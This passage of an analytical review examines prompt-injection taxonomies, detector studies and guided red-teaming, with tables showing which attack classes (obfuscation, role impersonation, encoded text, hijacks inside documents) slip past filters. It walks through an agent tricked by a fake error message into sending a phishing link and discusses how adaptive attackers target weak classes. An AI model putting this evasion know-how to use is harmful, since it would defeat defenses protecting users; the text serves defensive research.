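One objection to the third premise is that an empty cell in a taxonomy may not be a weakness, because the combination it represents may be impossible or harmless. A defender who fills every cell may waste effort on attacks nobody would use. The more serious objection is that labels can reveal only the kinds of gaps their taxonomy covers. The PIAtlas labels would not show that a benchmark lacks attacks on an agent's memory, because PIAtlas leaves out how attacks are delivered, and the nine dimensions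 would not show that a benchmark lacks emotional appeals.

#### What an average hides

Defenders can also use labels to see how much another layer of protection helps. For *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) wrote 25 attacks in each of ten classes and ran them against a simulated email assistant with four levels of defense. The first level had no defense, and all 250 attacks passed. The second blocked common keywords. The third added checks for suspicious structure, such as role-play cues, and the fourth added checks for manipulative or off-topic intent. The table shows the percentage of attacks that passed each filter.

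| Attack class | Keywords | Plus structure | Plus intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 84 | 72 | 76 |
| Splitting the command into pieces | 64 | 52 | 52 |
| Flattery and promised rewards | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| Emotional manipulation | 56 | 56 | 44 |
| False claim that the task is finished | 52 | 36 | 32 |
| Threats | 48 | 48 | 32 |
| Fictional framing | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| Direct override | 36 | 24 | 24 |
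| Command wrapped in code or data | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Role impersonation | 68 | 28 | 12 |
| Average of the ten | 56 | 43 | 36 |

The results for each attack class are more useful to a designer than the average, which falls with each layer and so makes every layer look worthwhile. The structural checks stopped ten of the 17 role-impersonation attacks that had passed the keyword filter, but none of the 14 emotional ones. The layers barely reduced the number of successful obfuscation attacks, which suggests that decoding text before checking it might help.

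These numbers show why reporting by class is useful, but they are poor evidence about which classes are dangerous. Wang counted an attack as successful if it got past the filter, without requiring that a language model obey it. The filters were sets of rules that imitated published defenses. With 25 attacks per class, a difference of one or two attacks means little. In the obfuscation row, one more attack passed the last level than the level before it, although Wang describes the last level as the previous one with checks added. That should be impossible if the checks only accumulate.

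Wang's most alarming figure, a 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, comes from a formula. The formula treats the two methods as succeeding independently, which gives 86.6%, and then adds a bonus that Wang assumed for methods that complement each other. Testing the combined attacks would have been more informative.

Averages can mislead with real systems too. The *AutoPI* paper cites ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that counts distinct vulnerabilities, each defined by a consequence, an attack method and an environment. In ASPIRE's comparison of three defenses, PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

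### Giving a detector the taxonomy

The first three premises could all be true without making any system safer, so direct trials matter more. In the simplest kind, researchers give a detector the list of classes and measure whether it then catches more attacks.

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial on jailbreaks. They asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva, a small Italian language model, over several turns of conversation. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. The researchers then sorted the attacks into seven families, such as persuasion, obfuscation and impersonation, with specific techniques under each.

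They kept 91 successful dialogues for the detection test, leaving out attacks on the system prompt and similar targets because they considered the intent behind those too subjective to judge. GPT-5 read the user's side of each dialogue and either named a jailbreak technique or answered "benign". It did this once without the taxonomy in its prompt and once with it.

| Result | Dialogues |
|---|---|
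| Caught both times | 58 |
| Caught only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Caught only without it | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

Detection rose from 60 of the 91 dialogues (65.9%) to 71 (78.0%). Of the 15 dialogues whose result changed, 13 went from missed to detected and 2 went the other way. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the dialogues were independent, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

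But the trial doesn't show that GPT-5 became a better detector, because all 91 dialogues were jailbreaks. A detector that answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%. A long list of tricks may just have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, including harmless ones. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, which may be reasonable for one conversation. But when attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate can add more false alarms than the 12-point gain adds correct detections.

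A second test gives some reason to suspect this. GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each dialogue, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the correct labels that it found. With the taxonomy, recall rose only from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the techniques one level below. This test differed from the first, since GPT-5 also saw the model's replies and had to pick out the techniques likely to succeed. Still, if the taxonomy helped by teaching GPT-5 to recognize classes, we would expect it to name them correctly more often than this.

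The taxonomy given to GPT-5 also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had refined it using attacks from the same student challenge as the test attacks. A fairer trial would use attacks collected after the taxonomy was final, include harmless dialogues, and compare the taxonomy with an equally long warning that didn't sort attacks into classes.

### Using classes to build training data

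*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, uses a taxonomy at an earlier stage, to build a detector's training data. HASTE begins with about 4,500 malicious prompts sorted into role play, objective manipulation (presenting a harmful goal as a harmless one), obfuscation and "other". It sets 1,000 aside for testing. A language model writes variations on the rest, spread across the four classes, and an existing detector screens them. The attacks it misses become starting points for the next round. After five or ten rounds, the researchers retrain the detector on what they have collected.

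The rounds produced attacks that were much harder to catch. In the most aggressive setup, the original detector's accuracy on the generated material fell from 96% to 32%. Retraining the detector raised its accuracy on the test set from 82.1% to about 94% in the best setups.

The results by class suggest that the 12-point improvement is not strong support for the fourth premise. These results show the effect of five rounds in the setup that built each new round entirely from missed attacks. "Altered" prompts are ones the researchers paraphrased, reformatted or gave odd punctuation.

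| Type of prompt | Original accuracy | After retraining | Original, altered prompts | After retraining, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70.4% | 89.7% | 27.6% | 89.7% |
| Obfuscation | 92.8% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Objective manipulation | 95.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Other attacks | 94.5% | 96.1% | 92.1% | 86.6% |
| Role play | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 92.2% |

Most of the gain came from harmless prompts. The original detector wrongly flagged about 30% of them, and retraining reduced this to about 10%. The retrained detector caught slightly more unaltered attacks but fewer altered ones in three of the four attack classes. The share of altered role-play attacks that it missed rose from 1.6% to 7.8%. This may well be a good trade, since a detector that flags 72% of altered harmless prompts is close to useless. But retraining mainly made the detector less likely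 to flag prompts, probably because the researchers balanced each training set with an equal number of harmless prompts, which did not require the attack taxonomy.

The class figures may contain a copying error, because the paper prints identical class results for pairs of setups whose overall scores differ. The large gain on harmless prompts appears in every retrained setup except the simplest, which neither altered the prompts nor reused missed attacks. Even that setup reached 92.8% overall after ten rounds.

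Chen and colleagues never ran HASTE without the taxonomy. Every setup spread its prompts across the same four classes, so their comparisons measure the effects of altering prompts and reusing missed attacks. The classes did help with diagnosis, because without the breakdown a reader would probably mistake the 12 points for better detection of attacks.

### Guided red-teaming

Testers can use a taxonomy to search for attacks as well as to label them. In their paper on PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis reported early experiments in which a language model used the taxonomy to refine AgentDojo's attacks against 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. They said that the success rate per attempt was within the range OpenAI reports for its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and that the attacks broke a high share of tasks at least once. They gave no exact figures and acknowledged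 that they still needed to compare the method with an unguided search.

*AutoPI* comes closer to providing that comparison. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice, while the attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. AutoPI goes through the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas one by one, using a language model to write a short attack of each kind for that scenario. On the seventh attempt, the agent sent the link after reading a fake error message in the article, which said that the summary was blocked and that the link should be sent instead. If every sub-technique fails, AutoPI uses the same language model to diagnose each failure and rewrite each failed attack up to three times.

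The unguided version doesn't use the taxonomy. It starts from one strong attack that comes with AgentDojo and keeps rewriting it, using the same model and kind of diagnosis. Damianakis and Psounis gave both versions up to 529 attempts at each of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |
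| Rewriting one strong attack | 67.0% | 20 |

The guided search found more ways to break the model but broke it in far fewer scenarios. For a tester who wants to know how many tasks an attacker could hijack, using the taxonomy was a poor use of effort. Together, the two searches broke 70.6% of the scenarios, only 2.4 percentage points more than the unguided search broke alone with 601 attempts.

The result depended on having a strong attack to start from. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, the AgentDojo attack worked in none. Rewritten versions of it worked in 12, and the guided search found attacks that worked in 14. A taxonomy may therefore be most useful when testers don't yet know what works against an unfamiliar system, though a difference of two scenarios is weak evidence for that.

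Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant model tested, the guided search broke 6 of 97 scenarios. Rewriting the one strong attack also broke 6, compared with 4 for the unchanged attack. The best rival tools broke 5. The paper's abstract describes AutoPI's lead over the other tools as 20% to 50%, which here amounts to one or two scenarios.

#### Is the variety real?

Damianakis and Psounis claim that the taxonomy's main benefit is more varied attacks, so they would reply that breaking the most scenarios is not the goal. Defenders reuse successful attacks as training data, and thousands of versions of one trick may teach a model to resist only that trick.

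The measure of variety is obviously circular, since AutoPI writes its attacks from the PIAtlas list and the researchers then count how many PIAtlas techniques appear. They sensibly labeled every tool's attacks from the text alone and compared equal numbers of successes. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner, 31 techniques against 22, shrank to 22.9 against 20.4 when the comparison used 98 successes from each tool.

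They also measured variety without any taxonomy, using encoders that place similar texts close together. AutoPI's attacks were only sometimes more varied by this independent measure, although they were more varied by its authors' own. Its successful attacks were the most spread out in the scenarios that the original AgentDojo attack could not break. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's were as spread out as AutoPI's according to one encoder and more spread out according to the other.

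The two searches also differed in more than the taxonomy. The unguided search had instructions to keep the style of the attack it was rewriting, so it is unsurprising that 99% of its successes retained a technique from the original. A closer comparison would be to ask the same model for 132 attacks that differ as much as possible, without giving it any classes. If those attacks were as varied as the ones from the guided search, the benefit would come from asking for variety, and the taxonomy would be unnecessary.

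### Does variety make a better defense?

None of the AutoPI experiments retrained a model, so the fourth premise depends on other work. The *AutoPI* paper cites an experiment on a method called ReTA in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training. The new attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites a study of jailbreaks in which covering more attack skills improved resistance to unseen attacks while the amount of training data stayed the same. If the amount had grown, the improvement could have come from the extra data rather than the variety.

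These results agree with the PIPETTE experiment, in which a smaller set of training attacks protected a model better than a larger and probably more repetitive one. Together they are fairly good evidence that variety helps, but weaker evidence on whether defenders need named classes to get it. PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique, while ReTA has no fixed list of classes and rewards attacks that earlier ones do not explain well.

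Training on one class can also weaken a model against another. According to the *AutoPI* paper, Anthropic found that training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. These classes differ in delivery, so a taxonomy that covers only technique would not have revealed the weakness. Including delivery might have helped Anthropic's testers find it, but only if they had tested pasted text after training on tool results.

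### The comparison still missing

A decisive trial would give three teams identical copies of a model and equal budgets for finding attacks. One team would search class by class, the second would look only for attacks unlike those it had already found, and the third would collect whatever worked. Each team would train its copy on the same number of attacks. Testers would then set all three models to the same false positive rate and attack them with methods from outside the taxonomy.

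Each existing trial lacks an essential part of this design. Giarrusso and colleagues compared results with and without a taxonomy but had no harmless dialogues. Chen and colleagues included harmless prompts but had no version without classes. Damianakis and Psounis compared guided with unguided attacks but trained no defense on either. They released the attacks that AutoPI generated, so another team could begin the training half of the experiment without repeating the search.

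## Whether detectors trained on known attacks recognize new ones

A detector overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose an engineer trains one on hostile emails from a hacking contest and on harmless trivia questions. The detector can separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether a text is an email. If it learns that rule, it will do well on more contest emails and trivia questions, but it will flag ordinary business mail and miss a hostile web page.

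Developers who use a taxonomy as a training plan hope the detector will learn what the attacks in each class have in common, so that it also catches attacks nobody has written yet. Researchers can check whether it does with four tests, each usually harder than the one before. The examples in the table assume a detector trained on emails that claim false authority.

| Test | What is new to the detector | Example |
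|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test split | The individual attacks | More fake-authority emails from the same collection |
| Held-out dataset | The source and its style | Fake-authority emails that another team wrote |
| Held-out class | The kind of attack | Encoded commands, when training included none |
| Adaptive attack | Whatever the attacker decides to change | An email that the attacker rewrites until the detector passes it |

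The adaptive test is the only one in which attackers try to evade the detector. The other three measure how well it generalizes to attacks written without that goal.

### New examples from a known dataset

Most published scores come from ordinary test splits. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained several detectors on about 27,000 prompts, with attacks in six classes ranging from direct overrides to encoded commands. Their best detector reached 0.988 on F1, a score that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, and it caught at least 95.8% of the attacks in every class. A vendor with these results could truthfully report that its detector covers the full taxonomy with no weak class.

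But every class had also appeared in training, and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Another of Shire and Kim's detectors, DistilBERT, caught at least 96% of every class in this ordinary test. When they changed the subject matter, it still caught over 99% of new attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of those phrased in the language of computer code. Subject matter is not a class in their taxonomy, so a class-by-class report would not have shown this weakness.

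*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies a stricter version of the ordinary test to injections that take effect only when some condition is met. It builds each attack from five kinds of parts, such as a condition word, a trigger and a payload. The researchers used 70% of the parts of each kind for training and the rest for testing, so no test attack reused a training part. With the attacks hidden in real emails, the detector caught 88.0% at a false positive rate of 4.7%. On the attack text alone, its AUC was 0.9999, but the researchers warn that a score this close to perfect doesn't show whether the detector generalized or learned a shortcut. The same kind of generator assembled the training and test attacks, so both results measure detection of new wording in a known attack structure.

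### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much ordinary tests overstate a detector's performance. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets, which together held about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples included jailbreaks, undisguised harmful requests, indirect injections and attempts to extract a password. The harmless samples included corporate emails from Enron and general questions.

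Fomin's main detector was a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, like the one Ye and colleagues trained. Fomin recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, at the end of each prompt and trained the probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

Fomin first tested the probe with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the samples, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe's AUC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, training on all the others and testing on the missing one. Over all these tests together, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means a randomly chosen attack scored below a randomly chosen harmless prompt 8.8% of the time in the held-out tests, compared with 0.4% in ordinary cross-validation.

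Part of that drop may come from combining the results. Each held-out dataset had a separately trained probe, so a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The accuracy figures for single datasets don't have this problem, and most of them also fell sharply. The table covers the six datasets that have an official test split.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, dataset held out |
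|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Overrides, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row matters most for protecting an email assistant. The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron messages as attacks when it had trained on other Enron messages, and 17.4% when it had not.

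The gap appeared in four models from three families and ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC. The failures also varied unpredictably between models. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the results of software tools, was held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

#### Did the detector learn to recognize datasets?

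Fomin suspected that the probes relied partly on recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. This would raise accuracy in the ordinary test, because 11 of the 17 datasets in the main results (Fomin merged two of the 18) contain only attacks or only harmless text. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. But single-label datasets can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

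To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin broke the model's activity into more interpretable features and examined the 50 with the most weight in a classifier. Fourteen of them lost at least half their weight, or reversed direction, when one particular dataset was left out of training, which suggests they may be shortcuts. Removing all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because the classifier could rely on other features instead. Fomin therefore does not claim to have shown that these shortcuts cause the gap.

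Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none raised or lowered accuracy by more than two points. The held-out results also don't predict how well a detector will work in use. The held-out test will be too easy if the datasets share methods, and it may be too easy or too hard if they look unlike a company's real traffic. It also doesn't include attackers who adapt.

### Holding out a whole class

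Fomin next left all the datasets assigned to a class out of training at once. If detectors learn attacks class by class, this should hurt detection much more than leaving out one dataset while others of the same class remain.

| Class | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole class held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
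| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For indirect injections, the difference was less than one point. The probe handled an unseen class almost as well as a familiar one, but its accuracy was only 62.3% to begin with, and training on two datasets of indirect injections had barely helped it with a third. On LLMail-Inject, the email contest, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets were removed from training, so it must have fallen on at least one of those.

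The results for harmful requests fit the theory that detectors learn by class. The two datasets in that class, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activity inside the model, and removing both from training lowered the detector's score by 26.5 points. A detector can therefore learn a class as a unit if its datasets resemble each other in ways the detector can use, but a shared label alone is not enough.

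An attack's class was also a poor predictor of the probe's accuracy on a given dataset. The averages for the three attack classes were within nine points of each other, but accuracy varied widely within classes. For indirect injection, it ranged from 63.0% on BIPIA, which hides commands in emails, tables and code, to 98.9% on InjecAgent. For harmful requests, it ranged from 42.8% to 90.8%.

For one of the seven remedies, Fomin used a taxonomy to plan training, reweighting the samples so that each attack category counted equally. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points. This is evidence against the idea that a detector needs the right proportions of each class. It is weaker evidence on whether collecting attacks from missing classes would help, because reweighting adds no new attacks. The PIPETTE experiment did change the attacks, and a smaller but more varied set gave better protection.

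#### How far were the classes really held out?

Fomin's jailbreak class consisted of two datasets. The Jayavibhav and Qualifire collections also contain jailbreaks, but Fomin labeled them "mixed" and kept them in the training data. The one-point drop for jailbreaks therefore cannot show that the probe recognizes jailbreaks without having trained on any.

Indirect injection has a different problem, because the class is defined by how an attack is delivered. A probe that has never trained on a hostile email may still have trained on the same wording in a direct prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would handle an unfamiliar technique, such as fake system tags. The class comparison also seems to come from a slightly different setup than the main results, since its 62.3% is lower than the main accuracy figure for any of the three datasets.

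A held-out class can be easy to detect when all the examples come from one source. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on one of six types of injection at a time and tested it on each of the others. The AUC was 1.000 for every pair, in all four combinations of task and prompt they tried. The probe measures how much of a model's attention goes to the developer's instructions rather than the data, which may well be a general sign of injection.

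However, all six types came from the researchers' own templates, and every attack asked the model to print one of 100 fixed strings, so the types differed mainly in how they introduced that request. A probe could do equally well by detecting something that only these templates share. Testing it on another team's attacks would help show whether it does. Attacks of a known type from a new dataset may be a harder test than a new type from the same dataset.

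A probe trained on one attack type already had a perfect AUC, but a probe trained on all six gave more accurate probabilities, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

#### Naming a class in the prompt

Fomin's paper also contains a result that favors taxonomies. Llama-3.1-8B itself acted as the detector, judging whether each prompt was safe. With basic instructions, it caught 11.0% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. When the instructions named indirect injection as something to look for, it caught 23.5% and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts. With three examples added, it caught 46.0% and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

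This is better evidence than the Rome trial, in which GPT-5 received a taxonomy but judged no harmless dialogues. Here the class name both improved detection and reduced false alarms. The judge still missed about three-quarters of the attacks, and other changes in wording had larger effects. For example, telling it to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93.0% but also raised false alarms to 18.9%.

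### Released detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Fomin trained new probes, whereas Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors that anyone can download: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the Deepset collection and kept it for every other test, much as a company does when it sets up a detector once and leaves it running.

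| Attacks | Missed by ProtectAI-v2 | Missed by Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Missed by Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Indirect injections with harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Indirect injections that hijack the response | 69% | 69% | 97% |

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% probability of being harmless. This is partly because the thresholds were low. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so it could miss an attack only by rating it more than 99.6% likely to be harmless. Biswas acknowledges this but also found that the average score of a missed attack was two to thirty times lower than the threshold. Sending borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of the missed attacks.

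Biswas ran the indirect injections against two small open models, and about 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. Attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

#### Splitting one class into two

Both kinds of indirect injection in the table came from BIPIA. Attacks in the harmful tier insert scams or misinformation. Those in the hijack tier change what the assistant does with its answer, for example by making it write in code, in reverse or in emoji. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 56% of the attacks across both tiers, so if Biswas had combined them, the detector would have looked mediocre at indirect injection in general. Separating the tiers showed that it caught most of the scams and misinformation but missed more than two-thirds of the hijacks.

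Biswas settled on this split after some earlier attempts failed. An earlier version used all of BIPIA, including planted instructions to recommend a book, and the detectors gave attacked and harmless documents nearly the same scores. Biswas then dropped the categories of harmless requests, arguing that a detector may be right to pass them. That is debatable, since an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email is vulnerable even if the instruction is only to recommend a book. The boundary between harmless requests and attacks is also unclear, as Biswas puts translation in the hijack tier but elsewhere lists translating a response as a harmless instruction.

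#### Harmful wording or an injected command?

Biswas then ran a two-by-two experiment to look for the cause of the blind spot. The detectors received instructions with harmful wording and hijacks with harmless wording, each both alone and inside a document. A detector that recognized injection itself would give commands higher scores inside documents, because they don't belong there. The table shows the average probability of attack that the two larger detectors assigned.

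| Detector | Wording | Alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Harmless hijack | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmless hijack | 0.523 | 0.070 |

Prompt-Guard-2 responded mainly to harmful wording. Inside a document, it scored harmful instructions about 14 times as high as hijacks, while the document itself made much less difference to the score. This fits its results on the two tiers and resembles Munirathinam's finding that fixed text patterns did worst on injections that looked like ordinary requests.

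ProtectAI-v2 had a different weakness. It scored hijacks fairly high on their own but much lower inside a document. To rule out length as the reason, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary prose or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in prose and 0.600 in padding, so the harmless prose was lowering the score. Attackers who use indirect injection benefit from this without extra effort, since their commands normally arrive inside ordinary documents.

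A better threshold would not have solved the problem for ProtectAI-v2, which missed at least 98% of the indirect attacks when Biswas reset the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model asked to judge whether each text contained an injection, missed 80.5% of the hijacks at the original threshold. But its scores mostly ranked hijacks above harmless documents (AUC 0.909), so a different threshold could have caught many more.

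These results rely on one source of indirect injections, which contains 210 attacks, all placed at the end of the text. The median input was only 19 tokens long, closer to a sentence than a typical email. Attacks might be even harder to detect in longer documents, but Biswas did not test this on the full set.

### A detector that did recognize unseen families

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report a far better result. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for users trying to extract an application's hidden instructions. They trained its main classifier on three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, holding out each of the four in turn. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives.

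AdvGuard has an easier task than an email scanner because it looks for attacks with a single goal and can analyze a whole session. It represents each question as a point and links it to the most similar earlier question if the two are close enough. Someone trying to extract a prompt tends to ask for the same thing in many ways, which creates a large, tightly linked group. The classifier uses the shape of that group and the strength of its links, not the words.

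All four held-out families also produce streams of related questions. On the five axes, they differ in search method: one paraphrases a request repeatedly, one optimizes it, one uses a trained AI agent and one mutates existing prompts. Holding one out therefore removed a way of writing the questions but kept the feature that AdvGuard detects.

Nayan and colleagues chose a feature that this kind of attacker can hardly avoid, so the attack's family mattered little. Using only the text of each question, their system caught 69% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations. Adding the links between questions raised this to 100%. The result is therefore more useful as a guide to designing detectors than as evidence that detectors generally recognize new attacks.

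A single hostile email does not produce the series of related questions that AdvGuard analyzes. Its group analysis begins only after about 30 such questions, and its threat model excludes attacks that arrive through documents or tools. Nayan and colleagues also acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection and that an attacker might spread questions over several accounts. Each run of the held-out test used roughly 1,000 harmless sessions and an equal number of attacks. Even with no false positives among 1,000 harmless sessions, the true false-positive rate could be up to about 0.3%.

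### False alarms on harmless text

Overfitting can also cause a detector to flag harmless text. If the phrase "ignore previous" appears often in the training attacks and rarely in the harmless examples, the detector may learn to flag the phrase itself. It would then block a question about how to make a spreadsheet ignore previous entries.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Biswas, 2026) sensibly tests detectors on both attacks from an unseen dataset and NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injections. A detector therefore cannot do well by flagging every prompt that contains those words. At thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of NotInject, yet it missed most of the indirect injections. The larger and smaller versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13% of NotInject.

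A language model wrote NotInject's prompts after being told to use such words, and the dataset's creators warn that it may understate the problem in realistic text. Shire and Kim therefore collected 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics from public datasets, including real conversations with chatbots. Their best detector, the one with an F1 of 0.988, flagged 31% of these and 48% of another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks. Both sets are deliberately difficult, and the detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary prompts. Still, a company whose staff discuss security all day would find it hard to use.

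Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the collected prompts. Part of the difficulty lies in vocabulary, since a simple keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts.

One way to reduce false alarms is to add harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. When Shire and Kim did this, false alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts they had written themselves but remained common on those from public datasets. Adding more examples of the same kind made little difference. They had sorted their own prompts into eight families, such as security education and harmless role play. A list of harmless classes can therefore mislead developers in the same way as a list of attack classes if all the examples come from one source.

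### What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents, 100 contain attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are true is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

A reviewer would have to open about 112 flagged documents to find one attack. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000. NotInject's 339 prompts are far too few to confirm a rate that low. To confirm it with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the detector on about 33,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

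Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections from held-out datasets when set to flag 3.0% of harmless prompts. With a stricter threshold that flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20.5%. Even at that threshold, if one document in 10,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. It may tolerate many if the assistant merely asks the user to confirm an action, but very few are acceptable if the assistant deletes the email.

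The same arithmetic applies to each class a developer adds to a detector. Suppose a new class accounts for 10 of the 100 attacks in those million documents, and covering it makes the detector flag another 0.1% of harmless documents. The company would get at most 10 more true alarms and about 1,000 more false ones. It might reasonably leave that class out, even though doing so would lower the detector's coverage figure.

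## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defense

Leaving a rare class out of a detector makes sense only while the class stays rare. An attacker who learns that a company's detector ignores encoded text can send nothing else, and the past frequency of encoded attacks is then a poor guide. The main argument against building a defense around a fixed list of attack classes generalizes this point:

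1. The attacker can observe the defense or guess how it works.
2. The defense is strongest against the classes on its list.
3. Other effective attacks exist and are cheap to find.
4. So the attacker switches to one of them, and the defense performs far worse than its test results suggested.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, since an attacker who must spend weeks finding an alternative may pick another victim. The conclusion also doesn't specify the alternative, which could be a listed class that the defense handles badly, a new wording of a class that it handles well, or something outside the list. A taxonomy can help defenders find classes that the defense handles badly, but it helps much less with new wordings and hardly at all with attacks that nobody has listed.

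### A detector with five classes

Suppose a company has sorted its past attacks into five classes and measured its detector on each. The figures are invented.

| Class | Share of past attacks | Detection rate | Misses per 10,000 past attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 40% | 99% | 40 |
| Fake system tags | 30% | 98% | 60 |
| Fictional scenarios | 15% | 95% | 75 |
| False authority | 10% | 90% | 100 |
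| Encoded text | 5% | 30% | 350 |

The detector misses 6.25% of past attacks. An attacker who has seen the table will send only encoded text, and the detector will miss 70% of those attacks.

Someone who favors taxonomies can point out that encoded text makes up 5% of the attacks but 56% of the misses. The company could not have learned this from its overall detection rate of 93.75%. If the company starts decoding text before checking it, and this raises detection of encoded attacks to 90%, the miss rate on the past mix of attacks falls from 6.25% to 3.25%. For an attacker who picks whichever of the five classes is detected least often, the miss rate falls from 70% to 10%.

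Then an attacker tries a sixth kind of attack, which dictates how the assistant's reply must begin. The detector misses 80% of these, so a larger share of the attacker's attempts gets through than before the repair. Every figure in the company's table stays the same, because the table has no row for this class. The repair also made no difference against anyone who already knew about the sixth class, since the detector would have missed 80% of their attacks all along.

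The same table supports both sides. The repair protects the company from attackers who repeat old attacks or know only the five classes, but not from anyone who uses a method outside those classes.

An attacker may not need a type of attack outside the taxonomy. If a detector misses 10% of attacks, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of getting at least one past it, although an attack succeeds only if the model then follows the injected instructions.

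### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, some meant to stop prompt injections and others jailbreaks, and is the source of the figures Willison cites. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions.

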